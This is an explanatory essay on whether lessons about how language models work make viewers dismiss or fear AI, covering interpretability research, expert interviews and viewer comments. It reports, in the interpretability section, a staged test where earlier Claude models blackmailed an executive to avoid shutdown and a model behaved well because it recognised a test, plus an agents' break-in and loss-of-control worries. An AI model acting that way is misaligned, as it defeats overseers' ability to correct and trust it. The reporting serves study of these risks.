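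"Stochastic parrot", the best-known slogan for the idea that language models are trivial, comes from a paper about their dangers. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. Lin describes the phrase as shorthand for a broad criticism of the models' scale, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text that reads as if a person wrote it. People who use the phrase to argue that there is nothing to worry about keep the point about meaning and leave out the rest of the criticism.

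Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "stochastic parrot" also doesn't mean the same as "next-token predictor". A program that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning, while real parrots copy sounds and don't predict anything. Bender and her colleagues were also writing when GPT-3 was among the newest models and developers did much less post-training than they do for current chatbots.

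In the passages that Piper quotes, Harper also complains that people fail to grasp the models' limits and don't see that these systems mimic thinking and feeling. That is a reason to be careful with a chatbot that seems to care about you. The blogger jsr6720 thought Harper's description was oversimplified but got to the heart of the matter, and took two worries from it, that users don't know where their conversations go and that companies train the program to reinforce what users already feel. So a reader can accept Harper's description and still worry, although more about privacy and flattery than catastrophe.

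Next-token prediction also explains some of the models' failures well. Millière and Buckner write that a model trained only to predict text has no intrinsic preference for what is true, useful or inoffensive. Its training rewards a plausible continuation, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. For example, GPT-2's continuation about 1880 described the first president "to resign under fire" in his final year, which sounds like a history textbook but never happened. Post-training helps only as far as the raters' judgments are good, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may well prefer a confident mistake.

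The way the program splits text into tokens also causes trouble. GPT-3 reads "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Most people would struggle with long sums if some numbers were split up arbitrarily. Millière and Buckner say this quirk explains much of why language models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers.

But these explanations apply to a model working alone. Lin criticises the Association for Psychological Science for warning authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", as if those were opposites. A product can combine the model with a search engine or a program that checks its work. In one test on recent facts, searching for relevant pages first raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent. In another, on questions about scientific papers, a system that retrieved and read whole papers was right in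 85.2 percent of the answers it gave, against 73.8 percent for experts with doctorates who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. So "it makes things up because it predicts tokens" explains well why a model working alone goes wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a particular product does.

### What is left when the argument fails

The dismissive argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. There may be better reasons to think that language models won't cause a catastrophe. For example, their abilities might level off, or companies might keep them away from anything important.

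Piper accepts this. She writes that a person can agree that AI does more than predict the next word and still conclude that it will never develop the kind of will that could turn against people. The same person could also reasonably start calling their representatives in Congress. One of her readers, who was also tired of the parrot slogan, had noticed the opposite mistake: some people argued as if disproving it also proved the most extreme predictions, such as AI far beyond human ability within five to ten years.

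Lin sees a similar error in people who watch one striking demonstration and assume that the system can do the same thing reliably. A model that repairs a video game once might fail at a similar job the next time, and even a model that never failed at this would be far from able to threaten anyone's life. To argue that catastrophe is likely, someone has to show that future models will be able to cause one and that the people in charge of them will fail to prevent it. Knowing that models predict the next token doesn't help much in judging either claim.

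## Does learning the mechanics show how little is understood?

If next-token prediction is a poor guide to what a model can do, a viewer of a mechanics video might ask who does know. The opacity claim is that nobody knows in much detail, and that hearing this makes viewers more careful. Anyone who welcomes that effect has to show that trained models are poorly understood and that this is a reason for care.

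### What developers know

Developers have a model's architecture, its training code and every weight. With these and enough time, someone could calculate by hand the exact probability that the model assigns to "Hayes" after a question about who was president in 1880.

They have no explanation of that probability shorter than the arithmetic itself. They usually can't say which of the billions of weights matter for the answer, what the intermediate results stand for, or which odd wording of the question would make the model name a different president. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

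Viewers can learn that training sets the weights and still assume that experts understand them, since the experts have all the numbers. A study of how one Claude model breaks lines of text shows why having the numbers isn't enough.

### How Claude breaks a line

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model trained on them has to predict the line breaks, which are tokens like any other. Even a model with 70 million weights, tiny by current standards, learns to do this. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

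Unlike a person writing a birthday card, the model can't see the edge of the page. It receives only a list of numbers standing for tokens, with no indication of how many characters each token has. In the main example, lines can be 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word, " aluminum.", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. To get this right, its vectors have to carry some equivalent of four numbers: the length of the line so far, the maximum width, the space remaining and the length of the next word.

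The researchers first used a tool that breaks the model's vectors down into millions of simpler patterns, called features, which each tend to respond to one kind of thing. Ten features responded to the position in the line. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

They then computed the average vector for each position from 1 to 150 and looked at how the 150 points were arranged. Six numbers per point were enough to capture 95 percent of the variation between the points. In that six-dimensional space, the points lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix when drawn in the three most important dimensions.

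A curve that winds through six dimensions can represent 150 positions with vectors of about the same length and still keep neighbouring positions distinguishable. A straight line would be simpler, but either neighbours would be too close to tell apart or the vectors for the last positions would have to be enormous. Giving every position its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also lets the model compare the position with the line's width, which lies on its own curve. Certain attention heads, which are units within an attention layer, rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the position is slightly short of the width. One of these heads alone would give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the model has several with different offsets, and their combined output separates the two cases. In the last step, the remaining space and the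 length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Attention heads in the first layers compute the character count. Roughly, each one estimates the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplies it by four (about the average number of characters in a token), and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

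Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the model. Erasing the six-dimensional part of the vectors had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the vector for one position with the vector for another changed whether the model broke the line. They also used what they had learned to cause a mistake. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where a new count might start, and some of the counting heads respond to it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly strings that appear in code, badly disrupted it.

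Sanderson's account of token prediction is entirely true of this model, but nobody could have worked out the helix from it. Scott Alexander uses the study to make the same point in his essay on levels. The researchers knew far more than any viewer, and their first attempts still "turned out poorly". They had trained small programs, called probes, to detect quantities in the vectors, but didn't yet know that the model represented the position and the width separately, or that the width appeared only at the line breaks. They still don't know how the model works out the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths. They also describe the counting in much more detail than how the model arrives at "aluminum".

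The study can also make the ignorance look less worrying, because the unknown method turned out to be an orderly way of counting once somebody looked hard enough. But Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these probably have tidier mechanisms. Their success on line breaks is therefore weak evidence of how easily anyone could explain something rare and messy, such as a lie. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an outside team looked for the same structure in models whose weights anyone can download. They recovered detailed position features, but found that AI-written labels for these features often missed what they did.

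### Surprised and alarmed

In the same essay, Amodei writes that people outside the field are "often surprised and alarmed to learn" that developers don't understand how their own AI works. This is very nearly the opacity claim. He offers no evidence or anecdotes to support it. He has presumably told many outsiders about this, so his impression is worth something, but alarmed people are easier to remember than indifferent ones. He also has a reason to stress the alarm, because the essay argues for more interpretability research, and Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from its own.

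The people he describes have been told that developers don't understand the models. Unless a mechanics video mentions this, its viewers would have to notice it for themselves, and feeling that they understand the models could easily make that harder.

At least one reader was alarmed but not surprised. In e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), a blogger writes that people must be able to look inside AI soon, "or who knows what may happen". He calls the inability to do so an old problem that has suddenly become urgent, so his alarm seems to come from Amodei's account of how fast AI is advancing rather than from learning that nobody understands AI.

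### From "not understood" to "dangerous"

Amodei thinks these outsiders are right to be concerned, but many poorly understood things are safe to use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Amodei's own list of things that people understand in principle but not in detail includes both economies and snowflakes. Only economies can ruin millions of people, and the reason has nothing to do with how well anyone understands them.

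A model that is hard to interpret is dangerous only if it is also capable of serious harm. GPT-2's weights were hard to interpret too, but it answered a simple question with invented political history and could not have designed a weapon. Viewers can't judge how capable a current model is from its arithmetic or from how hard that arithmetic is to interpret. They would have to use the model or look at its test results.

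The model also has to be used where its failures matter. If Haiku breaks a line in the wrong place, the result is a badly formatted email. Opacity sometimes makes AI safer by keeping it out of risky jobs. Amodei says that many financial and safety-critical businesses don't use AI because they can't set firm limits on its errors. He adds that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, which rules out a system nobody can explain. But other users may be less cautious. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview about interpretability, raises the possibility of models operating military equipment on their own, and writes that nobody can tell which models, if any, deserve such authority.

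Finally, there has to be no other good way to check. Aspirin was easy to check because millions of people took it and doctors could see the effects. Developers test models by watching what they do, and that is enough for many jobs. For example, a company can measure how often a model misreads invoices by giving it ten thousand of them and counting the mistakes.

Amodei gives two reasons why watching a model's behaviour may not be enough for the worst risks. A model that deceives people might behave well while they are testing it, so relying on its behaviour is a bit like asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. Testers can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, only by trying them. The "@@" example is a harmless version of the second problem. Somebody who tested Haiku on a thousand ordinary emails would conclude that it breaks lines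 well, and would have no reason to insert a stray symbol from a programmer's tool.

### Are researchers catching up?

If researchers could reliably read what a model is computing, they would have another way to check it, and opacity would be much less worrying. They have made real progress. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one commercial model by the time Amodei wrote his essay, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. AI systems help label these features, but T-Tech's results suggest that people shouldn't rely too much on the labels.

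In July 2026 Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to list some of the concepts a model is using but hasn't written down. For every token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the vectors at a given layer would change the model's chance of producing that token, then or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand passages. They could then use these averages to turn any vector into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

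Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the model's layers, the researchers found a pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced this intermediate step with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

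They also used the method on a staged test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail the executive. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before it had written a word. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

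This supports Amodei's worry that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. It is also a success for interpretability, since nobody could have found it by reading the model's emails. But the researchers may have changed more in the model than they meant to. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he warns that the method's errors probably matter more when researchers alter a model than when they only read it.

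Nanda's team replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the method to be moderately useful for suggesting what to look into, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. The Anthropic researchers can't make sense of some of the lists, and they don't know what causes a concept to appear in one. They don't claim that monitoring the lists would be enough to catch a model with a harmful plan, because behaviour that training has reinforced strongly enough might not show up in them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in their commentary that this already happens with line counting, where the number of characters in a line stays out of the lists unless the task explicitly requires it.

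Four other commentators, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, write that neither they nor Anthropic's team expected these results, and that the surprise should make everyone less confident about what they will find next. Anthropic hadn't designed the structure, and people had used Sonnet 4.5 for months before the company described it.

Researchers disagree about how far interpretability can go. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a kind of brain scan for AI within five to ten years. Nanda is more pessimistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that his team has stopped pursuing complete understanding in favor of work it can test on today's models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that he doesn't expect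 current research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise".

Checking is still worthwhile. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and that he has become "a big convert to probes", the simple detectors that didn't work for the line-break team at first. Probes work well when researchers know what to look for. The line-break team didn't know, and neither will people worried about a danger that nobody has foreseen.

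### Does opacity weaken the warnings too?

If nobody knows what a model is computing, nobody knows that it is plotting anything. People contradict themselves when they say "we have no idea what's going on in there" and then describe in detail how the model will turn on us.

Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that the opacity of the models makes it hard both to rule out the risks and to find definitive evidence for them. In 2025 he thought nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use, which left only "vague theoretical arguments". Some people found these thoroughly compelling and others found them laughably unconvincing, and he could sympathise with both. He thought proof was most likely to come from interpretability.

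He wrote that before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in showed people outside the company that agents can do damage nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that models seek power. Warnings can start from evidence like this instead of from the fact that nobody can read the weights.

How little people understand AI still matters for deciding what to do. Someone who finds a mushroom they can't identify has no particular reason to think it is poisonous, but they shouldn't eat it, because a wrong guess could kill them and leaving it means missing only a side dish. People could lose much more by holding back from AI, including medicines and scientific discoveries. So two people can agree about how little anyone understands AI and still disagree about whether to slow down.

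## What do the makers of the videos say about risk?

Viewers of a video about how language models work will learn that trained models are poorly understood only if its maker tells them. Grant Sanderson does so in his short video *Large Language Models explained briefly* (November 2024). According to *A video* (2025), a blog post that reproduces his description, he made it for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum, and viewers rather than sponsors pay for his lessons. Durham University's *Generative AI* recommends the video as an introduction, and LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, advise students to start with a video from his channel, 3Blue1Brown, on any topic that has one.

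### Six minutes between the definition and the caveat

Thirty-seven seconds into the video, Sanderson defines a language model as a sophisticated mathematical function that predicts the next word. Just before that, he describes a machine finishing a script one word at a time and says that when you use a chatbot, "this is exactly what's happening". Someone who believes that such explanations lead viewers to dismiss AI risk could point to the word "exactly".

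The passage that supports the opacity claim comes almost six minutes later, when Sanderson spends about twenty seconds saying that it is "incredibly challenging to determine" why a model predicts what it does. Viewers who stop at the five-minute mark hear the definition and a short account of human feedback, but not this passage.

An attentive viewer could realize this sooner. About two minutes in, Sanderson says that the weights entirely determine how a model behaves, and soon afterwards that no human ever deliberately sets them. Later, explaining how the program represents meaning, he says "somehow" three times in about half a minute. The numbers for "bank", for example, change to "somehow encode" the idea of a riverbank. He then says "the hope is" that each list of numbers picks up whatever the prediction needs. Each "somehow" refers to a part that nobody designed, but most people probably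 hear it as a figure of speech.

Sanderson doesn't say whether the difficulty of explaining a model is a reason to be careful with it. In the video, he then ends the lesson by calling the words a model generates "uncannily fluent, fascinating, and even useful". The text version on his website leaves that sentence out and ends on how hard the predictions are to understand.

On balance the script supports the opacity claim more, because Sanderson states the difficulty outright and never says that a model is *only* a function. The unofficial retelling of his lesson adds "just" to his definition. It also ends with the claim that everything else about a chatbot, including its "seemingly intelligent responses", is the prediction step repeated, which Sanderson didn't say. Someone who learned the lesson from that page could mistake this for his view.

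### Sanderson on AI outside the lesson

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), released on 30 June, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sanderson for an hour and a half about AI's progress in mathematics. Catastrophe came up once. Patel asked what the last job left for Sanderson would be, and Sanderson said he would probably be doing something like his current work until he died. Patel said that if the "doomers", people who expect AI to kill everyone, were right, it might be for the same reason. Sanderson replied with the old joke that if you set a man on fire, he's warm for the rest of his life, and added, "So that's where I am with AI."

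Either a worried person or someone who finds the worry silly could make that joke. He said nothing more about the danger, or about whether his videos change what people think of it.

Sanderson had much more to say about what models can do. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that generating text one token at a time is "a really weird way to produce stuff". He asked its host, Dwarkesh Patel, to imagine sitting in a locked box. Someone passes in a slip of paper, Patel predicts what comes next, and then his memory is wiped. After many rounds they show him the essay he has written, and he thinks it's awful. Sanderson suspects that this process is why models know so many fields well yet rarely connect them, since a surprising connection is an unlikely next token.

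He thinks the loop may hold models back, but also that it may be hiding an intelligence "locked inside that box". He would be surprised if the next three years didn't bring many more discoveries that connect distant fields. Patel doubted that the loop mattered much. He said some experimental models don't write token by token, yet their text isn't wholly different, so he would look at the training data instead.

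Sanderson has also come to think the models are more capable than he once did. He used to expect that AI would prove theorems and mathematicians would take over his own job of explaining them. Now he suspects that AI will explain them better than most people can. Years of teaching how the models work haven't led him to think they are stupid. However, he has also spent more than a year interviewing mathematicians about AI for a new series, so he has learned far more about it than somebody who has watched one short video.

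### A decade away, and nervous

Andrej Karpathy has said more about danger, in an interview better known for his prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI, by which he means a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) called this a "sobering assessment" and reported his warning that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do. Willison (2025) explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the interview opened with the claim that the "year of agents" would take a decade, where an agent means something you could hire like an employee or an intern.

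Karpathy was worried about AI even though he made these claims about ability and timing. In the same interview, he told Patel that he gets nervous about a "gradual loss of control and understanding of what's happening", which he called the most likely outcome. He expects people to add layers of AI to everything while fewer and fewer of them understand the result.

Patel objected that losing understanding isn't the same as losing control, since a president can have great power and understand little. Karpathy thought that was fair but still expected people to lose both. When Patel asked why they would lose control, Karpathy said he didn't know what this future would look like, but described the science fiction he would write about it. In his story, many competing AI systems become more and more autonomous, and when some go rogue the others fight them off. He also suggested a milder version,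 in which each system still works for somebody but society as a whole no longer gets the outcomes it wants.

Karpathy's prediction is vaguer than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. He didn't say that people would be unable to regain control, or that anyone would die. The "understanding" he expects people to lose is their grasp of the automated systems around them, not an understanding of a model's weights, which nobody has ever had.

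Karpathy's other remarks in the same part of the interview could easily reassure a listener. He said AI "is still fundamentally a program" and expected the economy to keep growing at around 2 percent a year. He thought it a mistake to imagine "God in a box" that could suddenly do everything. He could say all this and still be nervous because the loss of control he describes would come from people continuing to hand work to machines, as they have for a long time, and doesn't require a sudden superintelligence. A viewer who decides that AI is "just a program" therefore has reason to doubt some frightening stories about AI, but not Karpathy's account of losing control.

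Karpathy changed his mind about the ability of AI agents within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he said in October that agents "just don't work", but that by December he was leaving about 80 percent of his coding to them, up from about 20 percent in November. He still advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk", because the agents made the subtle mistakes of a hasty junior developer. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, one agent spent thirty minutes building a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

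He had understood how language models work the whole time, and he changed his mind about whether agents work because he used newer models. Someone who decides that agents work can become more worried about AI risk, less worried, or neither.

### Karpathy's explanation for why people disagree

In May 2026, Karpathy joined Anthropic, where he works on pretraining. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) reported that he had more than 1.4 million YouTube followers and quoted him as saying he planned to return to education "in time".

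That October he wrote a long post about why people have such different opinions of AI. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* describes how he grouped people by the AI they have used. He estimated that around 6 billion people have barely used a language model, and another 1 to 2 billion use free chatbots for things like simple research or writing. About 20 million use the best commercial models professionally for programming or mathematics, and 5,000 have access to the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

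*刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives Karpathy's reasons for the split in how people see AI. People who ask small questions never find out what a model can do with a hard one. Models are also much better at programming and mathematics than at everyday advice, because a computer can check the answers during training and companies can make a lot of money from those skills. And free users, paying users and laboratory staff see different products. In an earlier post in April, he described people who tried free ChatGPT once and laughed at its mistakes. He had seen the videos in which its voice mode can't work out whether to drive or walk to a car wash. He thought these people and the users of paid agents were talking past each other.

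If he's right, people dismiss AI because they have watched videos of a chatbot failing the car wash question, and lessons about matrices have little to do with it. But the numbers are his own estimates, and his post is about how capable people think AI is, not how dangerous. He also works for a company that sells agents, so he has a commercial reason to think that sceptics haven't used them enough.

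He does worry in the post that people can't check AI's work fast enough. He mentions that people were still doing the "archeology" of the Hugging Face break-in months later, and that mathematicians may need a long time to get through 722 manuscripts that an OpenAI model wrote. This is close to the loss of understanding he predicted a year earlier. The Chinese headline goes further and has him warning that only 5,000 people know how terrifying AI is. His words in Business Today are milder, describing a small group of professionals feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

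Neither he nor Sanderson says in these interviews and posts whether his own lessons make viewers more or less worried about AI. They may not have been asked, so their silence isn't evidence for the dismissal claim or the opacity claim.

### Should a lesson about matrices mention risk?

Teachers can have good reasons to leave risk out, the simplest being that the lesson is about something else. Sanderson had about seven minutes and a museum audience. A teacher who explains how a car engine works isn't denying that cars kill people, though the comparison is imperfect because everyone already knows about road deaths, while many museum visitors will never have heard a serious argument that AI could be catastrophic.

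Accuracy is a better reason to leave risk out of these videos. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a mechanics video, but experts disagree deeply about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and someone who explains matrices very well may know no more about that than the audience. When Patel asked Sanderson what students should do about AI, Sanderson said he wouldn't trust his own advice. A teacher who concluded from softmax that AI will cause human extinction would make the same mistake as a viewer who concluded from it that there is nothing to worry about.

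Teachers may also want to avoid hype. Karpathy complained about exaggerated claims in 2025, and some viewers think warnings about powerful AI are advertisements for it. A warning in the last minute of a video might make those viewers trust the other six minutes less. Karpathy would have this problem more than most if he made another video now, since viewers could reasonably wonder whether he was speaking for Anthropic.

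One argument for mentioning risk is that these lessons already go beyond the mechanics. When Sanderson calls a model's words fascinating and useful, he's telling viewers what the technology is good for, so there is also time for a sentence about what could go wrong. He could answer that viewers can check for themselves that a chatbot is useful, but can't check a prediction about the future. That is a reason against mentioning extinction, but not against mentioning that chatbots invent facts, which viewers can also check.

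Sanderson also told Patel that much of his job is deciding "what's worth saying in the first place", and that his audience trusts him to choose. Viewers who trust him that much might assume that a subject he leaves out doesn't matter. Probably not many would, since few people expect a lesson on matrices to cover catastrophic risks.

Makers could also say clearly where their explanation stops, without forecasting anything. Sanderson already does this, but late in the video. He told Patel that a good explanation can include things that are "a little bit wrong" and correct them along the way. That works for viewers who stay to the end, but museum visitors can leave at any time. Without lengthening the video, he could move his twenty seconds about unexplained behaviour next to the definition. Someone who left after a minute would then know that he had explained how the program runs but not why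 it answers as it does.

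## What do viewers write, and where does their scepticism come from?

Sanderson and Karpathy haven't said how their lessons change people's views of AI, but some people who follow explanations like theirs write about it afterwards. Many of the most detailed reactions come from readers of written explainers, which teach the same mechanics as the videos. Some readers now see the program as mere statistics, and for others the explanation confirmed their earlier scepticism. Others come away more impressed or uneasy, or complain that the explanation was too simple.

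### Reactions to an explanation

Hackaday, a website for people who build electronics, recommended an explanation of language models by the programmer Miguel Grinberg. Grinberg also explains training, but one reader thought his remark that all these models can do is guess the next word summarized the article best. The reader didn't write whether it made AI seem less capable or less dangerous.

A programmer on another forum described a similar reaction. ChatGPT had shocked them so much that they spent a month working out its design and drawing it on an office whiteboard, with the mathematics beside each step. They decided the design was wildly simple for something with such revolutionary results. They compared the AI companies to someone who takes the steam engine, builds a few enormous ones and sells them as the ultimate source of power. The programmer sounds a little like Weizenbaum's observer,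 who stops being impressed by a program once he could have written it himself. But they still called the results revolutionary, and used to gaze at the drawing in wonder during meetings. They had lost respect for the companies, which they accused of selling the technology as robot consciousness. Another commenter told them they were clueless if they thought the leading companies were doing anything equivalent to the whiteboard.

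It is harder to learn from readers who find their scepticism confirmed, because the explanation may not have changed their views. Hackaday introduced Grinberg's article by telling its readers that most technically minded people already understand that language models "have no idea what they are saying", and that a look inside would make this abundantly clear. Anyone who followed the link had therefore read the conclusion before the explanation. One commenter, who admitted to not having read the article yet, thought that AI was nothing but math.

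People who find that they already understood the models don't always conclude that AI is trivial, though. Users of Lemmy, a discussion site, discussed an explainer from Understanding AI that covers how hard it is to trace why a model produced a particular output. One reader, who had followed AI research for decades, was pleased to have been "substantially correct" about how the models work. But this reader thought ChatGPT might leave fewer and fewer gaps for the mystery of intelligence, as evolution did for creationism. To them, the simple mechanics meant that minds might be simpler than people suppose.

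The same reader had been told plainly that nobody can easily trace a model's reasoning, and called this a "fake problem". They argued that nobody knows which molecules go where in an oil refinery either, and that this doesn't matter because engineers have tested the process at a small scale and know what comes out. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people must follow every multiplication to trust a model. But the molecules in a refinery average out, so one odd molecule doesn't spoil the petrol, whereas an AI agent that runs one wrong command can delete a company's files.

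Another reader objected that nobody can predict a model's output with any certainty, and that the economy runs on predictable processes. The first reader partly agreed, replaced the refinery example with economic policy, which people constantly have to adjust, and apologised for possibly moving the goalposts. They now thought current models probably weren't suitable as the backbone of industry. The opacity claim predicts this kind of caution, but the reader reached it only after arguing with a stranger, even though the explainer had already described the problem.

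Some people were more impressed or uneasy after an explanation. A Hackaday reader who had read the introduction as far as the part on training still thought it was magic. Another reader there answered the claim that models have no idea what they are saying by asking whether one of our neurons has any idea what it is doing. On Lemmy, a reader quoted a passage about a research team that needed 25 pages to explain part of how GPT-2 chose the word "Mary", and still couldn't explain all of it. It reminded the reader of programmers who leave a comment in their code saying that they don't know why it works and that others change it at their own risk.

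These people were uneasy about how predictable or understandable the program is. Nobody went on to ask in the comments whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and no sceptical reader wrote that they had stopped worrying about one. Their comments therefore lack the last step of the dismissal claim, from what a model is to how dangerous it is.

### "Too simple"

In 2025 a blogger recommended Sanderson's videos in *How does a LLM work?* but was infuriated by Sanderson's definition of a language model as a mathematical function that predicts the next word. The blogger thought this described only the innermost part of a chatbot, and that something which merely predicted words could do little more than autocomplete, check grammar and recall simple facts. The blogger concluded that there had to be a lot of other machinery, and wrote that "ZERO videos" on YouTube explained it properly.

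The blogger is right that products add search engines and other tools to the model. But they also imagined separate components that interpret the user's question and package the answer. Chatbots don't need these, because the model itself does both jobs by continuing the script that Sanderson describes in the same video. The blogger believed that predicting words couldn't produce a conversation, but saw that ChatGPT can hold one, so they invented extra components to explain how. Someone else with the same belief could decide that the conversation isn't real and dismiss it.

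The blogger also followed a link under one of Sanderson's longer videos to interpretability research describing a single unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The blogger found it funny that even the designers "have lost the grasp" on how a model stores information. This viewer had learned through a video that nobody understands the models, which is the main fact behind the opacity claim. The blogger responded with sarcasm ("Wunderbar") and a suggestion to keep the whole thing magic, and didn't become noticeably more careful.

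Several Hackaday readers had the opposite complaint and wanted the mathematics that Grinberg had left out. One reader with a mathematics degree thought he had explained it at the right level.

The blogger who objected to Sanderson's definition also called language models "merely statistical inference machines", was fascinated by the reasoning that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek displayed, and laughed at how little its makers understand. A tally of viewers' reactions would therefore have to count this blogger in several categories.

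### Counting comments

Researchers have studied thousands of YouTube comments, but on videos about AI in general. Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected comments from 44 popular videos that appeared between December 2022 and February 2024, including news reports, interviews, panel discussions and some educational videos. Software classed 70 percent of 21,817 comments as negative and 28 percent as positive. Tu and Zhao (2026), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of Generative AI*, analysed more than 65,000 YouTube comments and found them mostly positive.

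The disagreement could come from the different videos or from the different software. Tu and Zhao used VADER, a program that works from a list of words with a score for each. Mahmoud's team used a small neural network trained on film reviews to recognise positive and negative sentences. Neither program identifies what a comment is negative about. One viewer asked why OpenAI couldn't cure cancer first instead of destroying jobs. The comment is angry, but we can't tell from it whether the viewer expects AI to escape human control.

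The researchers learned more when two of them sorted comments by hand, agreeing closely on where most belonged. They found six themes, including the views that AI lacks true creativity, emotions and soul, and that it might threaten humanity's existence. In *What Concerns Does ChatGPT Raise for Us?*, Song and Lee also found that fear for humanity's future was one of the main subjects in comments on 102 South Korean news videos about ChatGPT.

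Some commenters described AI as mechanical and still worried about it. One wrote, "Scary stuff. No emotions or truth, just information." Another compared AI to psychopaths, who learn to mimic emotions because they have none. The missing inner life frightened these two viewers, whereas the dismissal claim assumes that "just" makes a machine less frightening. A third, who understood the mechanics well enough to worry about reliability, wrote that ChatGPT was bound to make up stories because nothing in training checks whether a text is true.

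Mahmoud and colleagues' data can't show how many viewers think AI is trivial, partly because they removed about 10,000 comments under 50 characters as likely spam. That filter would have excluded viewers who wrote only "It's just autocomplete" (22 characters) or "this terrifies me".

It also matters that they chose videos partly by the number of comments. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that videos on controversial or ethical questions drew many comments, and that people were fascinated by the idea of conscious AI. A collection of much-discussed videos will therefore contain a lot of argument about AI and probably few lessons on the mathematics behind it.

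### What a comment can't show

Even a complete collection of comments under Sanderson's videos would leave out nearly all his viewers. The most-watched video in the Mahmoud study had about 6.4 million views, and no video had more than 6,958 comments, so that video had at most one comment for every 920 views. The people who comment may be unusually annoyed, enthusiastic or fond of commenting. Viewers who stopped worrying about AI while watching have little reason to say so.

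Websites then rank the comments. YouTube shows popular ones first unless the viewer chooses otherwise, and Lemmy lets readers vote replies up or down. A short joke about autocomplete can collect votes from people who already agree with it, while a long, worried comment gets few and appears lower down. The top twenty comments therefore show what this audience likes to see. Researchers who download every comment avoid part of this problem, but people also read the popular comments before writing their own, which may influence what they write.

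Nobody recorded what the commenters believed beforehand either. The Lemmy reader who said they had been substantially correct was judging their earlier beliefs from memory, after reading the right answer. The Hackaday commenter who hadn't read the article yet is a rare case where we know the earlier belief, which was already "nothing but math".

Comments can show that viewers have a reaction and how they put it into words. To learn whether an explanation caused that reaction, researchers have to assign viewers to different videos. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) does this with videos that present the models as machines, tools or companions.

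### Doubts that came before the videos

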